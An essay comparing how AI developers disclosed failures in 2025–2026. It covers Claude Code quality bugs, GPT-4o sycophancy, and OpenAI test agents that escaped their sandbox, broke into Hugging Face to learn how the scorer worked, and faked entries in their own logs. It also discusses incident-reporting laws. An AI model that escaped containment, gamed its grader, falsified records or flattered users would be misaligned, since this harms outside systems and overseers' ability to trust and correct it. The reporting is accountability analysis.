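The startup notices came close to reframing, since they presented a complaint about the product as something users could fix in their settings. The suggested change did address one of the causes. But on 26 March Anthropic had also introduced a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. Users who followed the notices and switched to high effort could still find that Claude had lost its reasons for editing a file, and no notice explained the problem. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

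The third change, made on 16 April, was a system prompt instruction for Claude to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no problems in several weeks of internal testing. When it later ran ablations with a broader set of tests, performance dropped by 3% on one test, and it removed the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic published the exact wording, as xAI had done with Grok's prompt in July 2025, so developers can add it to a prompt and measure the effect.

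Accounts of the timeline differ. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports six weeks, while Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes two months of complaints that turned out to be "grounded in real problems". Anthropic first says in its post that it had been looking into the reports "over the past month", but later says the investigation began in early March. The explanation came seven weeks after the first change.

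Anthropic also writes that "we never intentionally degrade our models". This is true in that it didn't change the models' weights. But it had knowingly chosen a default that did slightly worse in its own tests, and a programmer who opens Claude Code gets the model with that default. OpenAI and its critics had disagreed over the same distinction between a model's capability and its behavior in 2023.

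In 2025, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve the model. It may well have done so, since it says it could immediately confirm that the 2026 problems didn't affect those systems. But the new faults were in Claude Code, and neither the company's tests nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced them at first. Zvi Mowshowitz had worried that OpenAI would prepare for a repeat of sycophancy and miss the next fault, and something like that seems to have happened to Anthropic.

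Anthropic's new promises are more specific. It says it will test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get. It also reset usage limits for all subscribers, a small form of compensation that neither of OpenAI's GPT-4o posts offered. But it didn't say how many people the changes affected, although it had given such a figure seven months earlier.

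### Who announced the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) on hacking problems. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data. The public learned about the incident in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What became public |
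|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Someone, apparently an AI agent, had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were running OpenAI's models |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The agents had also used accounts on four other services |
| 29 July | Hugging Face | Its own postmortem, with code and evidence from its systems |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | The activity leading up to the break-in had begun in May |
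| 26 August | OpenAI | Some of its staff had seen warning signs in late May |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | Why the agents attacked, and how many took part |

Hugging Face found the intrusion and was the first to announce it. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face suspected an AI agent acting on its own. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized what had happened, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

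On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that an internal alarm went off on 19 July, that OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, and that it said so publicly the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from the company's Black Hat talk that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

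OpenAI deserves credit for going public within a day once it knew, but its first statement put the company in a flattering light. The statement was titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026), and "partner" is an odd word to use when OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI also wrote that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is accurate about the alarm on 19 July, but a reader could easily miss that Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier. OpenAI does say in the next paragraph that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems.

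OpenAI added a sentence on 28 July that has a similar problem: "No models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face." Customers were waiting for GPT-6 Astra at the time. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) found in the August report that at least one model that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July was of the Astra class, though not the version intended for the public. OpenAI's sentence was still true because it covered only the attack on Hugging Face and only models meant for release. The claim that nobody had "explicitly flagged" GPT-4o's sycophancy during hands-on testing was similarly narrow.

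### What did OpenAI's August report admit?

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The most damaging admission is that in late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have been able to. When the company dealt with a related security problem on 5 July, the leaders in charge didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. Tests resumed, and within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

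OpenAI wrote in the report, as Forlini quotes it, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary, published the same day, that they "should have". Only the second wording admits a mistake. OpenAI also wrote in the summary that "this incident should never have occurred", which goes further than anything it wrote about GPT-4o.

The company also admits that it didn't use working safeguards it already had. It was monitoring the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of trouble, but not in these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That isn't much of a test of the monitor, because OpenAI says it used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behavior.

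One of the new rules is specific enough to satisfy Google's reviewers. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's 2025 promise to give spot checks more weight was less specific. An outsider still can't see whether staff follow the 30-minute rule, but an auditor with access could.

Mowshowitz complained that the report has "essentially no verbatim model reasoning", and none of the employees' reasoning either. OpenAI's summary does quote more than a dozen snippets in which agents discuss what they are doing, and in some of them the agents recognize that the attack is probably unauthorized. The longer, more official report leaves these snippets out. Forlini also found the report dry, and contrasted it with the code and evidence in Hugging Face's postmortem.

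The more serious omission is the employees' reasoning, which the GPT-4o postmortem also left out. Mowshowitz interprets the report to mean that a team saw the message board and decided not to stop the work or tell its superiors. OpenAI's summary describes what the team saw but no such decision, and the company says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs. So we don't know whether the people who saw the activity in May thought it was harmless, assumed somebody else would report it, or were in a hurry. Each explanation would need a different remedy.

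Forlini also points out that OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it gave the agents. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether the agents ignored an explicit order to stay inside the test environment or never received one.

### How quickly did developers own up?

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached the live systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site summarizing another outlet's article, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this happened. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

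That is about one run in 23,500, and having both numbers is useful. Microsoft gave neither when it blamed Copilot's bad replies on "a small number of prompts". TechFeed also reports that one of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, continued after concluding that it was probably in a real system, and the configuration error doesn't excuse that. OpenAI's admission may well have prompted Anthropic to go through its records, so the disclosure may not have been entirely spontaneous.

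Google confirmed a case from May 2026 only after a press report in September. A company that keeps such a case quiet for four months looks safer during that time than one that searches its records and publishes what it finds. Public incident reports are therefore a poor guide to which developers have the most incidents. According to The Decoder, a May 2026 METR report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all contributed models and non-public information to the report.

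OpenAI was also slow to tell the Australian government about an incident involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In October 2026 Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, admitted that the company's response was "not good enough". He accepted responsibility more directly than most corporate statements do. But a later admission can't make up for the delay, because the people who run a health portal need to know about a problem early to check their records and close any gap.

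The eight tests don't measure speed, so the last row of the table adds it. For the two Hugging Face columns, the count starts on 11 July, when the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

| Test | GPT-4o, 2 May 2025 | Anthropic's bugs, September 2025 | Claude Code, April 2026 | Hugging Face, 21 July 2026 | Hugging Face, 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms behavior | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
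| Accepts responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Explains cause | Yes, provisionally | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, provisionally |
| Explains failed checks and who decided | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Corrects fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Checkable promises | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| States harm and reach | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
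| Lets outsiders verify | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Days from start of fault to account | 8 | 43 | 50 | 10 | 46 |

OpenAI gets only partial credit for responsibility in its July report because it said the models were its own but didn't admit a mistake. It gets partial credit for the correction in its August report because some of its research was still waiting for security upgrades. The stricter rules that followed may have helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra.

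Some of the delays are more excusable than others. Anyone could see that GPT-4o was flattering users, but a bug that spoils one answer in 125 is hard to find, and reconstructing what hundreds of agents did takes time. Anthropic could still have posted a short notice in March telling Claude Code users that it was investigating their complaints.

No developer fully explains who made the decisions. OpenAI comes closest in August, when it distinguishes the team that saw the activity in May from the leaders who didn't know about it.

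### What can outside investigators establish?

OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behavior. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report.

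METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had figured out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers they hadn't obtained in the intended way. This finding changed the accepted account of their motive. OpenAI had written on 21 July that its models broke in to obtain test solutions, and most news coverage called it cheating by theft.

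If the agents had wanted answers, OpenAI could have prevented a repeat by hiding the answers better. But agents that want to fool the examiner will keep looking for ways to do so even when they already have every answer. OpenAI's August summary also describes the agents' worry about the scorer, but it still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver".

METR also found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many tried to alter the records of their own actions. They faked some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the fakes that METR saw were small. This matters for any developer that relies on such records to find out what went wrong, and OpenAI's summary doesn't mention it.

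*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI had named that model first in July, and it is the one available to the public. Nearly all the rest came from an internal model that OpenAI has since blocked access to.

OpenAI could have published the same findings itself, but readers would have had less reason to believe them. When a company picks a dozen snippets of reasoning to quote, nobody else can tell whether they are typical. When it says it found no sign of a problem, it had a reason not to look too hard. Greenblatt searched the transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI, so his finding that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans is more credible than if the company had reported it.

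Outsiders can also report what the company held back. METR says that OpenAI let it quote only 30 snippets of raw reasoning, although its private report to the company had over 100. It also says that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Without such statements, readers of a corporate postmortem cannot tell how much is missing.

The arrangement had serious limits, and METR is open about most of them. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed to seven questions. The scope excluded what OpenAI's staff saw in May, the later attack on its own systems, the quality of its internal investigation and its planned remedies, so the investigators couldn't check the parts of the story most embarrassing to OpenAI's management. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and don't vouch for it. They couldn't run the main model, and they had so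 much text to read that they gave much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Outside reviewers also depend on developers to invite them back. METR writes that concern about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders affected some of its judgments about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers should assume that a report written under those conditions is, if anything, too gentle.

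METR had asked for more access than it got. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff, search the training data for similar behavior, and remove parts of that data to see whether the behavior disappeared. It got the transcripts and spoke with staff, and OpenAI invited the team back twice after METR pointed out gaps in the data. Without the rest, METR could describe what the agents did and what reasons they gave, but not which part of their training had made them behave that way. Anthropic has since asked METR to investigate its own incidents.

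The same kind of access would settle several questions about GPT-4o. In six days, an investigator could easily read the Slack channel about sycophancy and tell the public whether anyone had complained about HH before the launch, without publishing any employee's messages.

Finding the cause of the sycophancy would take longer, since METR expects a full investigation of this kind to take weeks or months. OpenAI would also have to show the investigators how it weighted its reward signals, which it might reasonably want to keep from competitors. METR's report suggests an arrangement in which the investigators see the weights, OpenAI removes the numbers from the published version, and the investigators say whether the omission changes the conclusion.

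## Why do developers admit some failures and contest others?

Developers seem most willing to admit a fault when they can describe it as a mistake in their process and nobody is suing them over it. The known cases fit this pattern fairly well, but they are too few to prove it. Evidence from hospitals suggests that admitting mistakes needn't be as expensive as lawyers fear. OpenAI's two posts about GPT-4o were voluntary, since none of the main laws on reporting AI incidents would have required them.

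### Five possible reasons

GPT-4o's sycophancy was easy to reproduce. On 26 April 2025, anyone with a ChatGPT account could type in a terrible business plan and watch the model praise it, so users would have disproved a denial within minutes. But companies sometimes deny obvious faults and admit less obvious ones. xAI called reports about Grok's sexualized images lies while Grok was posting the images in public, and Anthropic admitted to bugs that most users couldn't have reproduced on demand.

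OpenAI could also undo the update in about a day. Withdrawing a model is often expensive. O'Brien and colleagues note that products built on it may break, customers may leave for rivals, including less cautious ones, and the developer's contracts may not allow the withdrawal. They suggest offering customers an earlier model as a substitute to reduce these costs. OpenAI had one ready in GG, and most of the people affected were using its own app.

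When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked OpenAI how it responds to incidents, OpenAI cited the GPT-4o rollback as a successful use of its ability to withdraw models worldwide. But a developer can also admit a failure that it can't quickly reverse. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that the incident should never have occurred.

A lawsuit may discourage a company more from admitting that a fault injured a particular person than from admitting that its product has faults. When OpenAI published its posts about the GPT-4o update, nobody had publicly sued it over the update. When Adam Raine's parents sued over their son's death, OpenAI's lawyers blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. But OpenAI also admitted, after the Raines had sued, that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

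Who finds the fault may also matter. OpenAI and Anthropic admitted faults that many customers had complained about, while Google contested a startup's measurements and OpenAI contested a plaintiff's claims. Microsoft's response to complaints about Copilot doesn't fit this pattern, since those also came from users.

Richards and colleagues offer tentative evidence that organizations get better treatment than individuals. Microsoft wrote a blog post when its chatbot Tay offended users, but opened an official inquiry within a month when another of its AI products harmed an organization. Hugging Face is also an organization, and after the break-in OpenAI let outside investigators read its agents' transcripts, but it never offered anything similar to the people who used HH.

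The last explanation is that some failures are easier to present as honest mistakes. OpenAI could say that its tests had looked good and that it had weighed them wrongly, and Anthropic could say that its checks had missed three bugs. xAI would have found it much harder to describe the sexualized images this way, because Grok was editing photos as users asked it to.

Such a story can also lead readers to accept a claim they might otherwise question. In its post about Tay, Microsoft explained that it had tested the chatbot on small groups and that Twitter was then "the logical place" to reach a massive group. Richards and colleagues grant that most people accept learning from a wider group of users, but object that this doesn't mean the next group should be enormous. A milder version of this objection applies to OpenAI's second post. The company promised better tests and some trials with volunteers,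 but not to release the next personality more slowly, even though the April update had reached everyone in two days.

I am wary of calling this the real cause, because a company that admits a fault also chooses how to explain it. It can make almost any failure look like a process error by leaving enough out. OpenAI's account of trusting the wrong signals seems less complete given that user retention was an important measure of success.

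### Does it help to know who is responsible?

Richards and colleagues found no sign in the AI Incident Database that companies answer for a failure more often when everybody knows whose system it was. The same organization had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents where the developer and deployer were both unknown made up 9.4% of the database, but 29% of the incidents with a tagged response.

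The second comparison makes more sense given that most of the incidents with no known culprit involved deepfakes, and the "responses" came from victims, parents and legislators. In one case, fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school led parents to organize and politicians to propose new laws, partly because existing law seemed to offer the girls little help.

The first comparison is weaker than it looks because only 48 incidents had a tagged response. The 33% figure represents 16 incidents, and 45% would have been about 22. A gap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. The data therefore give no reason to think that a known developer answers more often, but they don't show that it answers less often.

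The ChatGPT failure belongs to the group of incidents in which one company builds the system, runs it and harms its own users. Richards and colleagues found seven such incidents with responses. In three, lawmakers or existing laws had forced the company to respond, and in the other four the response was mostly insubstantial. OpenAI's post of 2 May 2025 would have stood out among them, since no regulator had forced OpenAI to write it.

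### Why can't the cases settle it?

The cases are 13 episodes at five companies, including four episodes at OpenAI. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations are missing from these cases. The factors also tend to occur together. GPT-4o's fault was easy to reproduce and to reverse, customers found it, nobody had sued over it, and OpenAI could describe it as a process error. Any one of these factors, or some mixture of them, might explain OpenAI's candor.

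The most useful comparison is between two episodes at xAI. In July 2025 and January 2026, Grok publicly posted appalling material, and xAI could change the system within days. The company apologized the first time and attacked the press the second, which suggests that visibility and reversibility don't fully explain how developers respond. In July, xAI could blame old instructions that an update had accidentally restored, but in January it had no such explanation and may also have worried about laws on sexual images of children. The comparison can't separate the effect of having an accident to blame from that of legal risk, and Elon Musk's mood may also have mattered.

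Some developers contest a report because it is wrong, as Google may have done with the screenshots it called fake. Such denials are weak evidence of how a company behaves when it knows it is at fault.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because each came to light when somebody eventually produced evidence. If a developer denies a real fault and the evidence never appears, the case looks like a false alarm or disappears. A regulator could collect a sample of complaints to developers, including the dull ones, and check how each company responded. Until someone does that, my best guess is that the process story and the threat of litigation matter most.

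### What candor costs and earns

The two reputation experiments mentioned earlier disagree about apologies, and an older one suggests why the answer might depend on the kind of fault.

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed people a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. In one version the accusation was not knowing the tax rules well enough, and in the other it was breaking them on purpose. An apology restored more trust when the accusation concerned competence, and a denial restored more when it concerned integrity. People seem to think anyone can make a mistake, but a person who admits to cheating once will probably cheat again.

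This gives a company a reason to admit a testing failure and to deny or leave out anything that looks like greed. OpenAI's postmortem fits that advice closely, whether or not anyone at the company had it in mind. It said the company had trusted the wrong test, which is an admission about competence, whereas saying that the company liked the version that brought people back every day would have sounded like an admission about integrity.

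The same researchers found that apologizing worked better when later evidence showed guilt, and denying worked better when it showed innocence. Thousands of users were saving screenshots, so OpenAI could be fairly sure that later evidence would confirm the fault. This is probably the best argument for the first explanation, that developers are more candid about faults that people can see.

A company can also disclose its own bad news before anyone else does, which researchers call "stealing thunder". In an experiment, Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005, *Stealing Thunder*) found that people rated a company as more credible when it did this, and that those who found it more credible also thought the crisis less severe. OpenAI couldn't do this with the flattery itself, because users had already reported it. But it did so when it revealed that it had overruled its testers, which no reporter had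 yet uncovered. This may help explain why the second post impressed people whom the first had not.

All these experiments measure what people think shortly after learning about a stranger or a company they have no stake in. Someone who has used ChatGPT every night for a year may react differently, and a favorable rating doesn't show how many people will sue.

The University of Michigan Health System provides evidence about how admitting errors affects lawsuits. In 2001 it began telling patients when it had made a medical error and offering them compensation. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compares the health system's records from before and after the change.

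| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The average monthly cost of liability also fell by 59%. But malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during the later part of the study, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the program. The health system employed its own doctors and ran its own insurance company, which made quick settlements easier than they would be for most hospitals.

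*Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) is a later study with a better design. It followed four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar program and compared them with hospitals that hadn't. New claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the four, most other measures didn't change significantly, and liability didn't get worse at any of them. These results are more modest than Michigan's, but I would put more weight on them.

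Both programs combined candor with money, so neither can show what candor does alone. The evidence on candor alone is less encouraging. Most American states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, in the hope that doctors will apologize more and patients will sue less. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) studied claims against doctors in one specialty over eight years. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery, but made little difference for surgeons. The researchers didn't observe the apologies themselves, but they suggest that an apology may alert a patient to an error the patient would otherwise have missed.

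The risk that an admission will prompt new complaints should worry a chatbot company more than a surgeon. Surgical patients usually know when something has gone wrong, but a user whom ChatGPT flattered into a bad decision may still think the advice was excellent. Such users could have first learned from OpenAI's posts that they had grounds for complaint. A hospital can also admit its mistake privately to one patient and offer compensation, whereas OpenAI had no list of the users it had harmed. The hospital studies show that admitting fault needn't be ruinous, but they didn't test admissions made without offers of compensation, as a developer's might be.

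### Would the law have required OpenAI's account?

In April 2025 none of the three main sets of rules on reporting AI incidents applied yet. New York's still doesn't.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Applies since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
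| Computing used to train the model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline for first report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Recipient | State emergency services office | State financial services department | EU and national authorities |

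Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. The law might not cover GPT-4o even if the sycophancy failure happened today. OpenAI hasn't said how much computing it used to train the model, but rough outside estimates put it at several times 10²⁵ operations, below California's threshold.

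Suppose that GPT-4o did count. The text of the act, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
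4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The April update doesn't fit the first, since nobody stole or tampered with the weights. It doesn't fit the third, because OpenAI replaced the model in a day. It doesn't fit the fourth either, because GPT-4o was flattering its users, not evading its developer.

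Only the second needs much thought. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft. Even if HH had encouraged 60 people to stop taking their medication and all of them had ended up in the hospital, it would be hard to argue that HH had done any of these things.

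If California had required OpenAI to report the failure, its second post would have met the deadline. OpenAI says the problem was clear by 27 April, so the report would have been due on 12 May, ten days after that post. But a mandatory report would have been much less informative than OpenAI's posts. It must give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause. The report is also exempt from California's public records law, and the public gets only an annual summary that anonymizes and combines the details.

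SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements, but the ban is mostly limited to statements about catastrophic risk. So it wouldn't cover OpenAI's description of GG as "more balanced", even if someone proved that description misleading.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four-part definition as California, so the April update would fall outside it for the same reasons. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer knows of an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. Had the update been covered, counting from 27 April would have put the deadline at 30 April, the day after OpenAI's first post.

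The act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it doesn't let members of the public sue. It expressly leaves large developers free to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, so a company could report an incident to the state and then blame the user. The state is already preparing to enforce the act. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026.

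The European rules come closest to requiring what OpenAI wrote. The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists OpenAI as a signatory. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules first applied to models released from 2 August 2025, so they would not have covered GPT-4o on that ground either.

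GPT-4o probably passes the lower European threshold, and Europe's definition of a serious incident is much broader than California's. It includes a death, serious harm to one person's health, and serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Flattering someone's business plan wouldn't count, but it could count if a user had stopped taking medication because of the model's praise and become seriously ill, provided OpenAI knew of the case or had reason to suspect it.

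OpenAI wasn't looking for such cases in April 2025, and a developer that doesn't look for them has less to report. The Code partly addresses this. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must monitor sources such as media reports and give users a clear way to report incidents. They must then tell the authorities about the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the corrective action and the root cause. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the rollback counts as the resolution, the deadline would have been 28 June 2025.

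That list would have filled the largest gap in OpenAI's posts by requiring the company to say whom the model harmed. But the report goes to officials, and the developer can still give the public a vaguer account or no account at all.

A different New York law addresses this fault most directly. In October 2026 the governor signed a chatbot law for minors that restricts sycophantic or emotionally manipulative responses and the encouragement of disordered eating, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Once it takes effect on 1 June 2027, a 15-year-old who asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs would have some legal protection from the answer GPT-4o gave, but an adult would not.
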